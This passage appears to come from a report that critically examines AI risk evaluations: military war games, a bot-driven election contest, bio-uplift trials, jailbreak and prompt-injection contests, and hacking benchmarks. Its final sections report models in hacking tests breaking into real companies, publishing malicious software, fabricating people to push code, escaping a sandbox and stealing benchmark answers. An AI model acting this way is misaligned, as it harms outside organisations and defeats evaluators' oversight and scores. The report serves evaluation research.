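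Rankings of models are less stable. Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk". Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, was among the least forceful models on Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions and never chose to use nuclear weapons. The two studies used different versions of the model and different formats, so their results don't contradict each other, but a government couldn't rely on either to choose a cautious adviser.

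Follow-up studies often change several things at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the design of Rivera and colleagues but uses different nations, scenarios, actions and models. A finding that is replicated despite these changes is more credible, but when a finding isn't replicated, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders. Panda and Reddie point to the training text, since published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them. The pattern is older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research showing that war games involved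 more nuclear use when the US military first replaced human players with computer models.

### Four thousand simulated voters

In 2025 the University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran Capture the Narrative, a contest in which student teams used AI bots to influence a fictional election. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) reports that 108 teams from 18 Australian universities took part over four weeks. The voters were 4,000 AI characters with their own backgrounds and opinions. The organisers assigned teams alternately to the two candidates and allowed each team up to 40 bots on a closed social network. The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of the network's content.

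The left-leaning candidate, Victor, won narrowly. The organisers then reran the election without the teams' bots. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026), a reprint of an article by the organisers, says that the right-leaning candidate, Marina, won the rerun with a swing of 1.78%. The organisers conclude that the students' campaign changed the result.

If the 1.78-point swing is a change in vote share, it amounts to about 71 of the 4,000 voters, and chance might account for it. The simulated voters changed their minds partly at random, so two runs could differ even with identical posts. As a rough guide, if each voter had tossed a coin, two elections would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The simulation's actual randomness could be smaller, because voters began with political loyalties, or larger, because they all read the same news and could shift together. Repeating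 each version of the election twenty times would have shown how much the result varied by chance.

The swing is also a poor measure of what one campaign could achieve. Both candidates had bots working for them, so the swing is only the net effect, and each campaign might have moved many more voters than that.

A more basic problem is that the organisers decided how persuadable the simulated voters were, using a formula that set the chance that a voter's opinions would change after reading a post. A different formula could have produced a swing of 0.2 or 20 points from the same posts. The students also had an unusually small audience, with almost 1,800 bot posts for every voter. At that ratio, a campaign aimed at ten million people would need nearly 18 billion posts in four weeks.

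In *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025), Hammond Pearce, one of the organisers, asks readers to imagine the effect of a full year of such campaigning. The contest shows that students with inexpensive AI tools can fill a network with plausible posts, but it can't show what a year of those posts would do. Evidence about persuasion has to come from real people. For example, Scientific American reports that the candidate preferences of more than 2,000 US adults moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale after they chatted with an AI.

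Other simulations have no human participants. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes ten AI operators promoting a fictitious candidate to 40 AI users. Researchers varied whether the operators knew who their teammates were and whether they held strategy sessions. This is a reasonable way to study whether bots can organise themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether people would believe them.

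### Planning a biological attack on paper

War games about biological attacks have judged plans, because organisers can't let anyone carry out an attack. The best-known exercise is a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three played terrorists or other non-state attackers in four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility.

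The plans made with AI were statistically indistinguishable from the others. According to the certification company AI CERTs, they scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. Some participants said the models saved time but gave them no information they couldn't find in published work, and others complained of refusals and vague or wrong answers.

The study had too few teams to detect anything but a very large effect. With eight teams in one group and four in the other, the averages had to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the standard deviation was one point, the test would probably have missed a one-point improvement from AI. The result is good evidence against a dramatic improvement from the models of 2023, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

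Those models are also far weaker than today's, so the finding gives no reassurance about current systems. A more sensitive repeat that could reliably detect an improvement of half a standard deviation would need about 63 teams in each group. At 240 hours per team, that is more than 30,000 hours of work, not counting the time judges would spend reading the plans.

A successful attack also takes more than a better plan. The judges scored the written plans, and nobody tested whether the teams could have carried them out. A plan may fail in the laboratory for reasons that neither the team nor the judges foresaw, so researchers have also run trials of practical laboratory work.

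### More runs, same scenario

AI players partly address the complaint that war games have too few runs, since, as Payne points out, models can play thousands of games. But repeating one scenario only gives a more precise estimate of what happens in that scenario. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers and still treated each scenario as a single unit in their statistics. They also warn that the backgrounds of the two people who wrote the scenarios may have shaped what the test covers.

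The list of options also affects the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 19% of answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached, so the original crisis list was somewhat narrow but not badly misleading. The two arms control options were less adequate. Models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead.

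Human players pose a different problem because they know nobody will get hurt. Before Capture the Narrative, students said they would feel guilty about spreading misinformation, but those who answered the survey afterwards reported much less guilt, regret and anxiety. Vassar and colleagues think the competition's lack of real consequences may have weakened these feelings. Officials in simulated nuclear crises may likewise take risks they wouldn't take in office, although they might also play cautiously in front of colleagues.

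Defenders of war games reply that the games were never meant to estimate probabilities. A planner who discovers an overlooked option can prepare for it without knowing how likely it is, and one run may be enough to find it. In the Arctic game, the AI invented a baseless but plausible-sounding legal justification for Russia's presence, and the attachés had to debate how to answer it. Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that simulations could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and question their assumptions before a real crisis.

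This is a good defence of games as a source of ideas, but the claim that they train people well needs its own evidence, and the little available here is discouraging. UNSW designed its contest partly to teach students to recognise bots, but the students were no more confident of spotting them afterwards. Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. Officers who rehearse against an AI playing Russia that never threatens nuclear war may be less prepared if the real Russia threatens it.

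## Who enters, what the prizes reward, and how both change the results

A contest's headline figure often comes from a small share of its entrants. In Gray Swan's 2026 indirect prompt injection contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants produced about 88% of the activity, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Those 50 averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 80.

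### What fifty people do to an average

The published success rate pools all attempts, so people who try more often count for more. Suppose that in a contest with the same concentration of attempts, the heavy users succeed in 5% of their attempts and everyone else in 1%. The pooled rate would be 4.5%, although nearly nine in ten participants have a rate of 1%.

In the real contest, the 50 participants with the most successes had about 88% of all successes, and the 50 with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts. If these were the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else did. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the concentration to a small number of skilled participants, but persistence could explain it just as well. The people who made the most attempts may still have been more skilled, because people who keep going run out of easy targets and are left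 with harder ones.

Concentration also makes the published confidence intervals too narrow. Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow implies roughly 90,000 independent attempts. But one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, because people have particular skills and reuse their ideas. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

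1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts by the same person. If 50 people made 88% of these attempts, *m* is about 1,600. Suppose that *ρ* is only 0.01, which would mean that people's own success rates typically differ from the average by about two percentage points. The variance is then about 17 times larger and the interval about four times wider, from roughly 4.2% to 5.4%. Tool-using agents would still have a clearly higher rate than coding agents, at 2.5%, but differences of a few tenths of a point between models could easily be chance.

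Wider intervals correct only for chance, but Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about bias. If the fifty heavy users aren't like the attackers a company worries about, the rate will be wrong however many attempts they make.

Claims about "the crowd" also need caution. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page that markets the Arena to AI developers, advertises a network of more than 23,000 people. In the 2026 contest, about fifty of them produced most of the data, and one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks. Dziemian and colleagues link sudden rises in successful attacks on two models to such reusable attacks, so those models might have looked safer if a few people had not taken part. A large field is still useful because organisers can't tell in advance which entrants will produce most of the data.

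Some entrants drop out before they produce any data. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that of the 149 teams that registered for a contest between AI agents, 24 obtained a valid score and 11 earned a rank by completing both tracks. It concludes that the ranking measured the teams' engineering habits as well as their agents' ability.

### Who stays away

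Organizers can find it hard to attract the entrants they want, as Palisade did with its AI vs Humans contest. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to welcome the chance to advertise that their agents beat most people. None accepted, and most didn't reply.

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 |
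| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups stayed away because they already had customers or preferred to prove themselves through bug bounty rankings. A start-up that entered also risked a poor public ranking. Alias Robotics, which entered without an invitation, had the highest-ranked agent. The nine absent companies may have had better or worse agents, so the result is a lower bound on what AI agents could do that month.

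The people who matter most for risk are even less likely to enter. A state's hackers have no reason to show their methods for a few thousand dollars, and a criminal who already has a working attack would risk losing it by entering. Secrecy rules or employment contracts prevent some experts from taking part. How these absences affect the results depends on the format.

| Format | Who is likely to be missing | Probable effect |
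|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | State hackers, criminal groups, companies with private tools | Understates the best attackers |
| Contests to break a model's rules | People already using an attack, weapons specialists | Understates the best attackers, overstates casual ones |
| Prediction tournaments | Experts who think the risk is too small to be worth months of work | Raises the experts' estimates |
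| Simulated campaigns | Serving leaders, professional propagandists | Unclear |

An AI agent's rank in a capture-the-flag contest depends partly on which people enter. Open contests attract many beginners, so an agent can rank high even if it would lose to most professionals. The results also understate what the most dangerous attackers can do, because state hackers don't enter.

Contests to break a model's rules attract volunteers who are better at it than an ordinary user with bad intentions. Most of the people Anthropic invited to its first classifier test had tried to jailbreak models before, and some hunted bugs full time, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. They can test whether a skilled hobbyist could get past a safeguard, but they are poor substitutes for an intelligence service, which could spend years on the problem and combine jailbreaking with knowledge of weapons.

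Contest rules can exclude methods as well as people. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the published rules of the 2025 agent contest, required entrants to write every attack by hand. This requirement was fair to entrants, but real attackers can use software to try thousands of variations.

Self-selection probably biases experts' forecasts of catastrophe upwards. People who believe that AI could kill everyone have more reason to specialise in the subject and to spend four months debating it. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament may therefore have been more worried than AI researchers in general. They could still be right, since studying the subject may also make people worried, but their median forecast shouldn't be treated as the opinion of the whole field.

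### What the 2025 contest paid for

Prize rules affect what a contest measures, because entrants look for whatever earns money. The 2025 agent contest divided its $171,800 in prizes as follows.

| Reward | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and scenario, with ties decided by speed |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for every break |
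| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break a model in every scenario of a wave |
| Wrongful refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new people to succeed |

About three-quarters of the money depended on the number of breaks. An entrant could score only once for each combination of model and scenario, but could use the same attack on all of them. Gray Swan required the wrongful refusals an entrant submitted to differ meaningfully from one another but set no such condition for breaks, so entrants had a financial incentive to reuse a good attack rather than look for a new one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of near-identical attacks in the contest's data, as one would expect under these rules.

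Breaking the weakest model earned as much as breaking the strongest, so entrants had good reason to start with the weak models once they knew which those were. The leaders eventually ran out of easy combinations and had to attack the strong models, so the strong models may have faced more skilled opponents on average. If so, the published attack success rates understate how much safer the strong models were. Failed attempts carried no penalty, which encouraged attempts that were unlikely to work and lowered the attack success rate for every model.

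The contest rewarded coverage well. Five people each broke about 95% of all the combinations, which few would have attempted for a single prize. But one excellent attack on one difficult scenario earned very little. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks would share a $15,000 pool, at $5 each. Nobody received a payment until their total reached $100.

### Three winners from one set of attacks

Suppose three people enter a contest with three models and nine scenarios. Ana breaks each model in eight scenarios, but none of her attacks works on more than three combinations of model and scenario. Ben breaks only the strongest model, but he breaks it in all nine scenarios, using a different attack each time. Chloe has a single attack that works on every model in the same five scenarios.

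| Entrant | Total breaks | Models broken in every scenario | Combinations broken by best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Ana wins if the organisers reward the most breaks, Ben if they reward breaking a whole model, and Chloe if they reward the most widely useful attack. If they paid $5 a break and a $300 bounty for a whole model, but didn't pay out totals under $100, Ben would receive $345, Ana $120, and Chloe nothing, because her total would be only $75.

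If a contest paid only for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works in all nine scenarios, its organisers could truthfully announce that nobody had found one, even though the three entrants had made 48 breaks. A developer that wants to repair as many weaknesses as possible would learn most from Ana's results, while one that fears a single attack spreading among criminals should worry most about Chloe's.

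Changing the rules can also change the kind of data entrants produce. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, compares two contests at the hacking conference DEF CON. In 2023 entrants looked for one-off prompts that would make several models misbehave, while in 2024 they had to report flaws in a single model. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the 2024 grand prize for the best single submission, explains that these flaws had to be missing from the model card, the developer's published description of the model. Such a contest yields fewer successes to count, but the developer should learn more from each one.

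The wording of the task may also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including incentives and the expertise required. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions, adapted from five real exercises, and made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Naming a risk either very broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it with intermediate precision.

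That experiment kept the attacker and the method fixed, so the differences must come from the instructions. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the instructions matters, because examples, definitions and length varied mainly between the five original texts. The attacker was also an AI model, which prize money doesn't affect. People might respond differently to the wording, and they certainly respond to incentives the experiment left out.

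### What a working attack is worth elsewhere

The 2025 contest paid about $2.80 per successful attack, and the 2026 contest, with $40,000 in prizes, paid about $4.60. Companies offer far more for the most serious findings. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists maximum rewards of $35,000 at Anthropic for a new jailbreak technique and $20,000 at Google for a flaw in its most important AI products. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for an exceptional, critical security flaw, about as much as the 2025 contest's whole prize pool.

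Contest prizes and company bounties reward different things. Most attacks that succeed in a contest would earn nothing from a company, whose bounty programme may exclude jailbreaks or pay only for one that works on every question. The difference in pay matters to the few people who find a widely useful attack. In the 2025 contest, such an attack might have won a series of $300 bounties and a high place on the leaderboard, while a company might have paid a hundred times as much for it. But the best-paid programmes for jailbreaks admit people by application or invitation and require a non-disclosure agreement, so an unknown entrant may have no realistic way to collect that money.

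Contests also offer reputation and job opportunities. Gray Swan offered the ten people with the most breaks fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at AISI. By June 2025, it had hired more than ten of its participants as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025). For someone who wants a career in AI security, a public ranking may matter more than the prize money, and it gives them a strong reason to submit everything they find.

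There is no direct evidence that participants hold findings back, though some have reasons to. Gray Swan promised not to train its own defences on the attacks, but it told entrants that they would be helping AI companies secure their models. An attack submitted this year may therefore fail next year, so a regular competitor might save a good one for a contest with larger prizes. The late successes in Anthropic's public challenge came after the company had announced cash prizes, which is consistent with people waiting for payment, but also with people learning as they went.

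Organisers could test for one kind of withholding by running the judges on attempts that entrants chose not to submit. The 2026 contest had about 204,000 of these. Some of the successes among them would be oversights or attacks that the entrant wrongly thought had failed. Many clear successes from experienced competitors would be more suspicious. The test would miss any attack that a competitor never typed into the platform.

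### Organisers with something to sell

Gray Swan sells Shade, which tests models automatically, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects them in use. According to its *Latest News*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform, and investors have put $40 million into expanding the business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the 2025 prizes, and all three had models in the contest.

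A company that sells protection gains when every model fails, because customers then have a reason to buy. A company that sells testing to AI developers also has a reason not to embarrass them. These two interests do not necessarily cancel out, since an organiser could satisfy both by stressing that all models are vulnerable and saying little about which developer did worst. Gray Swan has published the ranking of models, which counts in its favour.

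Gray Swan also publishes safety results for individual models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and uses attacks from 19 Arena contests. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items favour a particular developer.

Makers of AI agents have a simpler conflict of interest when they report their agents' rankings. *Cybersecurity AI*, from Alias Robotics, gives its agent's highest rank during each contest beside its final rank. At Cyber Apocalypse, the agent ranked 22nd after three hours and 859th at the end. The paper uses the highest ranks to report that the agent beat 99% of teams on average across five contests. By final rank, the average is about 94%, so the share of teams ahead of the agent was nearly six times as large.

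Giving early ranks is defensible because the developers stopped the agent before several of the contests ended, but a team that chooses its best moment after the event will always look better than one judged at the finish. The paper also promotes the company's own AI model, which it says cuts the cost of heavy use from $5,940 to $119. The paper is still useful evidence because it gives both early and final ranks, so readers can compare them.

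Organisers of both large Arena contests hid the models' names as a safeguard. In 2025, experts from the UK's AISI also judged appeals, although AISI was a sponsor. The US institute that later became CAISI joined as a second judge, but too late to affect most of the contest. Gray Swan (2025) announced the addition on 2 April, four days before the contest ended.

Sharing data may be the best of these safeguards, because it lets others look for mistakes. Gray Swan gave the full 2026 data to the UK and US institutes, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes CAISI's part in the analysis. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a downloadable model, but not on any of the companies' closed models. Independent researchers therefore can't recalculate the main success rates. The institutes have the data to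 do so, but their staff helped write the paper, so their check isn't fully independent.

### Repairs that organisers could make

Organisers could remove some of these problems by controlling who attacks what and for how long. No published study compares the same contest with and without such controls, so the evidence that they work is indirect.

Assigning targets at random would stop skilled people from concentrating on particular models. In the 2026 contest, each participant saw a randomly chosen model first but could then switch. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's association, goes further by rotating groups of 20 to 30 people through every model, with 25 minutes on each. Three randomly assigned judges decide each result by majority vote. Participants can still choose their tasks. They will also have had more practice by the last session, so the order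 of the models should vary between groups.

Fixing the number of attempts makes success rates easier to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports results from Gray Swan's automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts had been independent, it would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks much better than the single-attempt average would predict. A company therefore can't calculate the danger from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate alone, and testers have to measure success rates at different numbers of attempts.

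If organisers measured entrants' skill beforehand, they could better tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because the entrants were weak. Anthropic asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters. But *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the mix of experience among the people Anthropic invited, and fewer than half of them became active, so the mix among active participants could be quite different.

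In a student hacking contest, Tang and colleagues found that 85% of participants with neither AI nor hacking expertise solved at most one challenge, while 91% of those with AI expertise but little hacking experience solved several. How much people appear able to do with AI would therefore depend heavily on which group made up most of a contest's entrants. However, the percentages could come from groups as small as 13 and 11 people, and participants rated their own expertise. A short test on a standard target before the contest would measure expertise more reliably than self-ratings.

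Dividing competitors by skill can also leave too few in the group that matters. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a hacking contest with separate tracks for 29 students on a security course, 265 other students and 5 experts. If all five experts fail at a task, the success rate among experts like them could still be as high as 45%. Organisers who want to learn about skilled attackers would have to recruit them deliberately, and probably pay for their time whether or not they succeed.

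Reporting results per participant prevents a few people from dominating the average. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) gave 20 people 45 minutes each to get language models to produce stereotypes. They averaged 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes per person. Because everyone had nearly the same time, these averages describe a typical participant much better than the pooled rate of an open contest would.

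Equal time has a serious drawback, though, because a 45-minute session excludes attacks that take weeks to develop, and persistence is one of a real attacker's main advantages. Organisers could first compare models in a controlled phase, then look for the worst failures by letting anyone attack any target for as long as they like. They should report the two phases separately, because the second would again depend on a small number of very active people.

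Organisers can fix some problems without running a new contest. They already know who made each attempt, so they could calculate confidence intervals by resampling people instead of attempts. They could also remove the most active participants from the data one at a time and check whether the ranking of models changes. If removing one person reversed the order of two models, readers would know not to choose between those models based on the contest.

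## Contest results compared with controlled studies and real incidents

In 2026 the think tank RAND published two studies of the same CTF challenges. In the first, people who could consult AI chatbots did little better than people who couldn't. In the second, an AI agent solved every challenge in under an hour.

### One set of challenges, two results

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains of increasing difficulty. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

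Access to AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Novices who solved a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference could also be due to chance.

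The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, and that AI raised completion from 30% to 48%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, which includes both no effect and more than doubling the completion rate. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because when both groups fail, the difference between them is bound to be near zero. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both.

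Sperisen and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, the same challenges that the people in the trial had been given eight hours to attempt. It solved them all for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

Both results can be true because the trial measured what people achieved with advice, while the retest measured what software achieved almost alone. A person with a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the answer, carry it out and notice when it fails. Half of the people with AI also met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied showed the same weakness in how people used AI, since an agent built on the same family of models the participants used outscored most of the human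 teams.

The retest used improved models, but it also changed the software around them and the operator, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents would separate the effects of the model and the software, and a trial of novices with Claude Code would show whether they can get the same results as the researchers. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some people would find installing it daunting, but they expect that barrier to fall quickly.

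RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June. The retest used models that anybody could buy in April, so the trial's reassuring result was out of date before RAND published it. Trials with human participants take months, so their results will keep going out of date before publication unless researchers also run the latest agents on the same tasks shortly before they publish.

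It is also unclear whether AI helps more skilled or less skilled people most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that at Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, AI brought large gains to experienced teams and weaker results to less skilled ones. RAND's figures suggest the opposite, as does the comparison of NeuroGrid's whole field with its top 5%. RAND, unlike NeuroGrid, assigned AI at random, but the gap it found between novices and technical participants is too uncertain to settle the question.

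### When the work is in a laboratory

An AI agent can carry out a whole hacking challenge, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work. RAND's earlier study of biological attacks could assess only written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

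In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The groups were nearly equal in size, and these percentages represent four and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A combined analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

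The models of the time did well on written biology tests, but those tests overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the lab. Like the RAND trial, this one can't rule out moderate uplift. Its result may stay valid for longer, though, because better software can give clearer instructions but can't yet do most of the physical lab work. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same model.

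### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a university's working computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets and no planted flaws. Ten professionals received $2,000 each for up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, counting only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. Each confirmed flaw earned points for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it.

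| Tester | Flaws reported | Confirmed | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 0% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 18% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 45% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 43% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 43% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4 |
| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 3% | 25.4 to 111.4 |

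The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as the two agents that refused, but those models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A model's refusal in one harness is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse in another.

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third instead of second if ranked only by number of confirmed flaws or only by technical difficulty, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring method. However, each agent had only one run, so chance could easily have moved it several places. The top professional had also scouted the network in advance.

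About a third of the five agents' reports were false alarms. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false alarms, but a company's security staff would have to investigate each one. These errors would matter less to a criminal, who loses only a little time on an attack that doesn't work.

The study's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant used only GPT-5, beat five professionals and had the 45% false-alarm rate. The variant that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither the $18 nor the $59 includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout.

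Using GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the challenges it attempted and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, they scored 53.2 and 19.4 respectively. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep notes, divide up the work and continue. Short puzzles with a single target barely test those abilities, so two agents with the same CTF score can differ greatly in how they perform against a real organisation.

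CTF players are also told where to look. ARTEMIS missed four flaws that people had found, but it found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints. It had more trouble spotting a weakness among thousands of machines than exploiting one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites a much older example of the same problem, in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them.

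In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. Some of the overestimate comes from memorisation. On one benchmark they list, success fell by 29% after its makers removed 71 cases in which models had memorised material. Lin and colleagues suspect that benchmarks can also underestimate ability, because leading models scored around 50% or less on several of them at a time when criminals were already using such models successfully.

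Even the live test did not include a real defence, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for this work, which usually takes one or two weeks.

### Tests that reached real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability broke into organisations unrelated to the test. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

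| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What it did outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Couldn't find the flag on the fictional company's system | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Looked for an indirect route to its target | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them |
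| Internal research model | Couldn't reach its target | Broke into one company's application, and stopped after recognising that it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then failed to abort the task | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

The incidents show that skills exercised in CTFs can work on real targets. The Opus 4.7 case also shows how a score can understate the danger. Claude failed to capture the flag from its intended target, so a scoreboard would have recorded a failure, but it did break into a real company's systems. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says the models used only basic techniques against weak passwords and similar faults. Anthropic knew of three affected organisations by then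 and had reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

These successes don't provide a success rate. The internal model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and got into one organisation. That is a low rate per target, but one success may be enough for an attacker that doesn't care which company it hits. CTF competitors, by contrast, are given their target in advance.

The AISI *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour on AISI's own cyber ranges, where it had deliberately enabled internet access. In 122 runs of seven models in July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was a GPT-5.6 Sol run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

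Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, whereas Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006. The rates differ mainly because the conditions differed, and neither indicates how often an agent in ordinary use would do this. Among the 43 runs, most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

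A more serious case involved OpenAI models taking a benchmark, ExploitGym, rather than a CTF. According to Siddik, ExploitGym has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, as Anthropic notes in its July account. This took skill beyond finding planted weaknesses. Stealing the answers also undermines the score, since a model that does so would appear to have solved the tasks.

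### What "this is a simulation" does to a result

In July 2026 Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as an operational failure. It said Claude had been wrong about where it was, arguably with good reason. By September Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on the model's own explanations. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up.

Researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly said so about only 1%. When the researchers replayed one decision with added evidence that the target was real, the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often, in about 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the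 public internet made it abandon its original route every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

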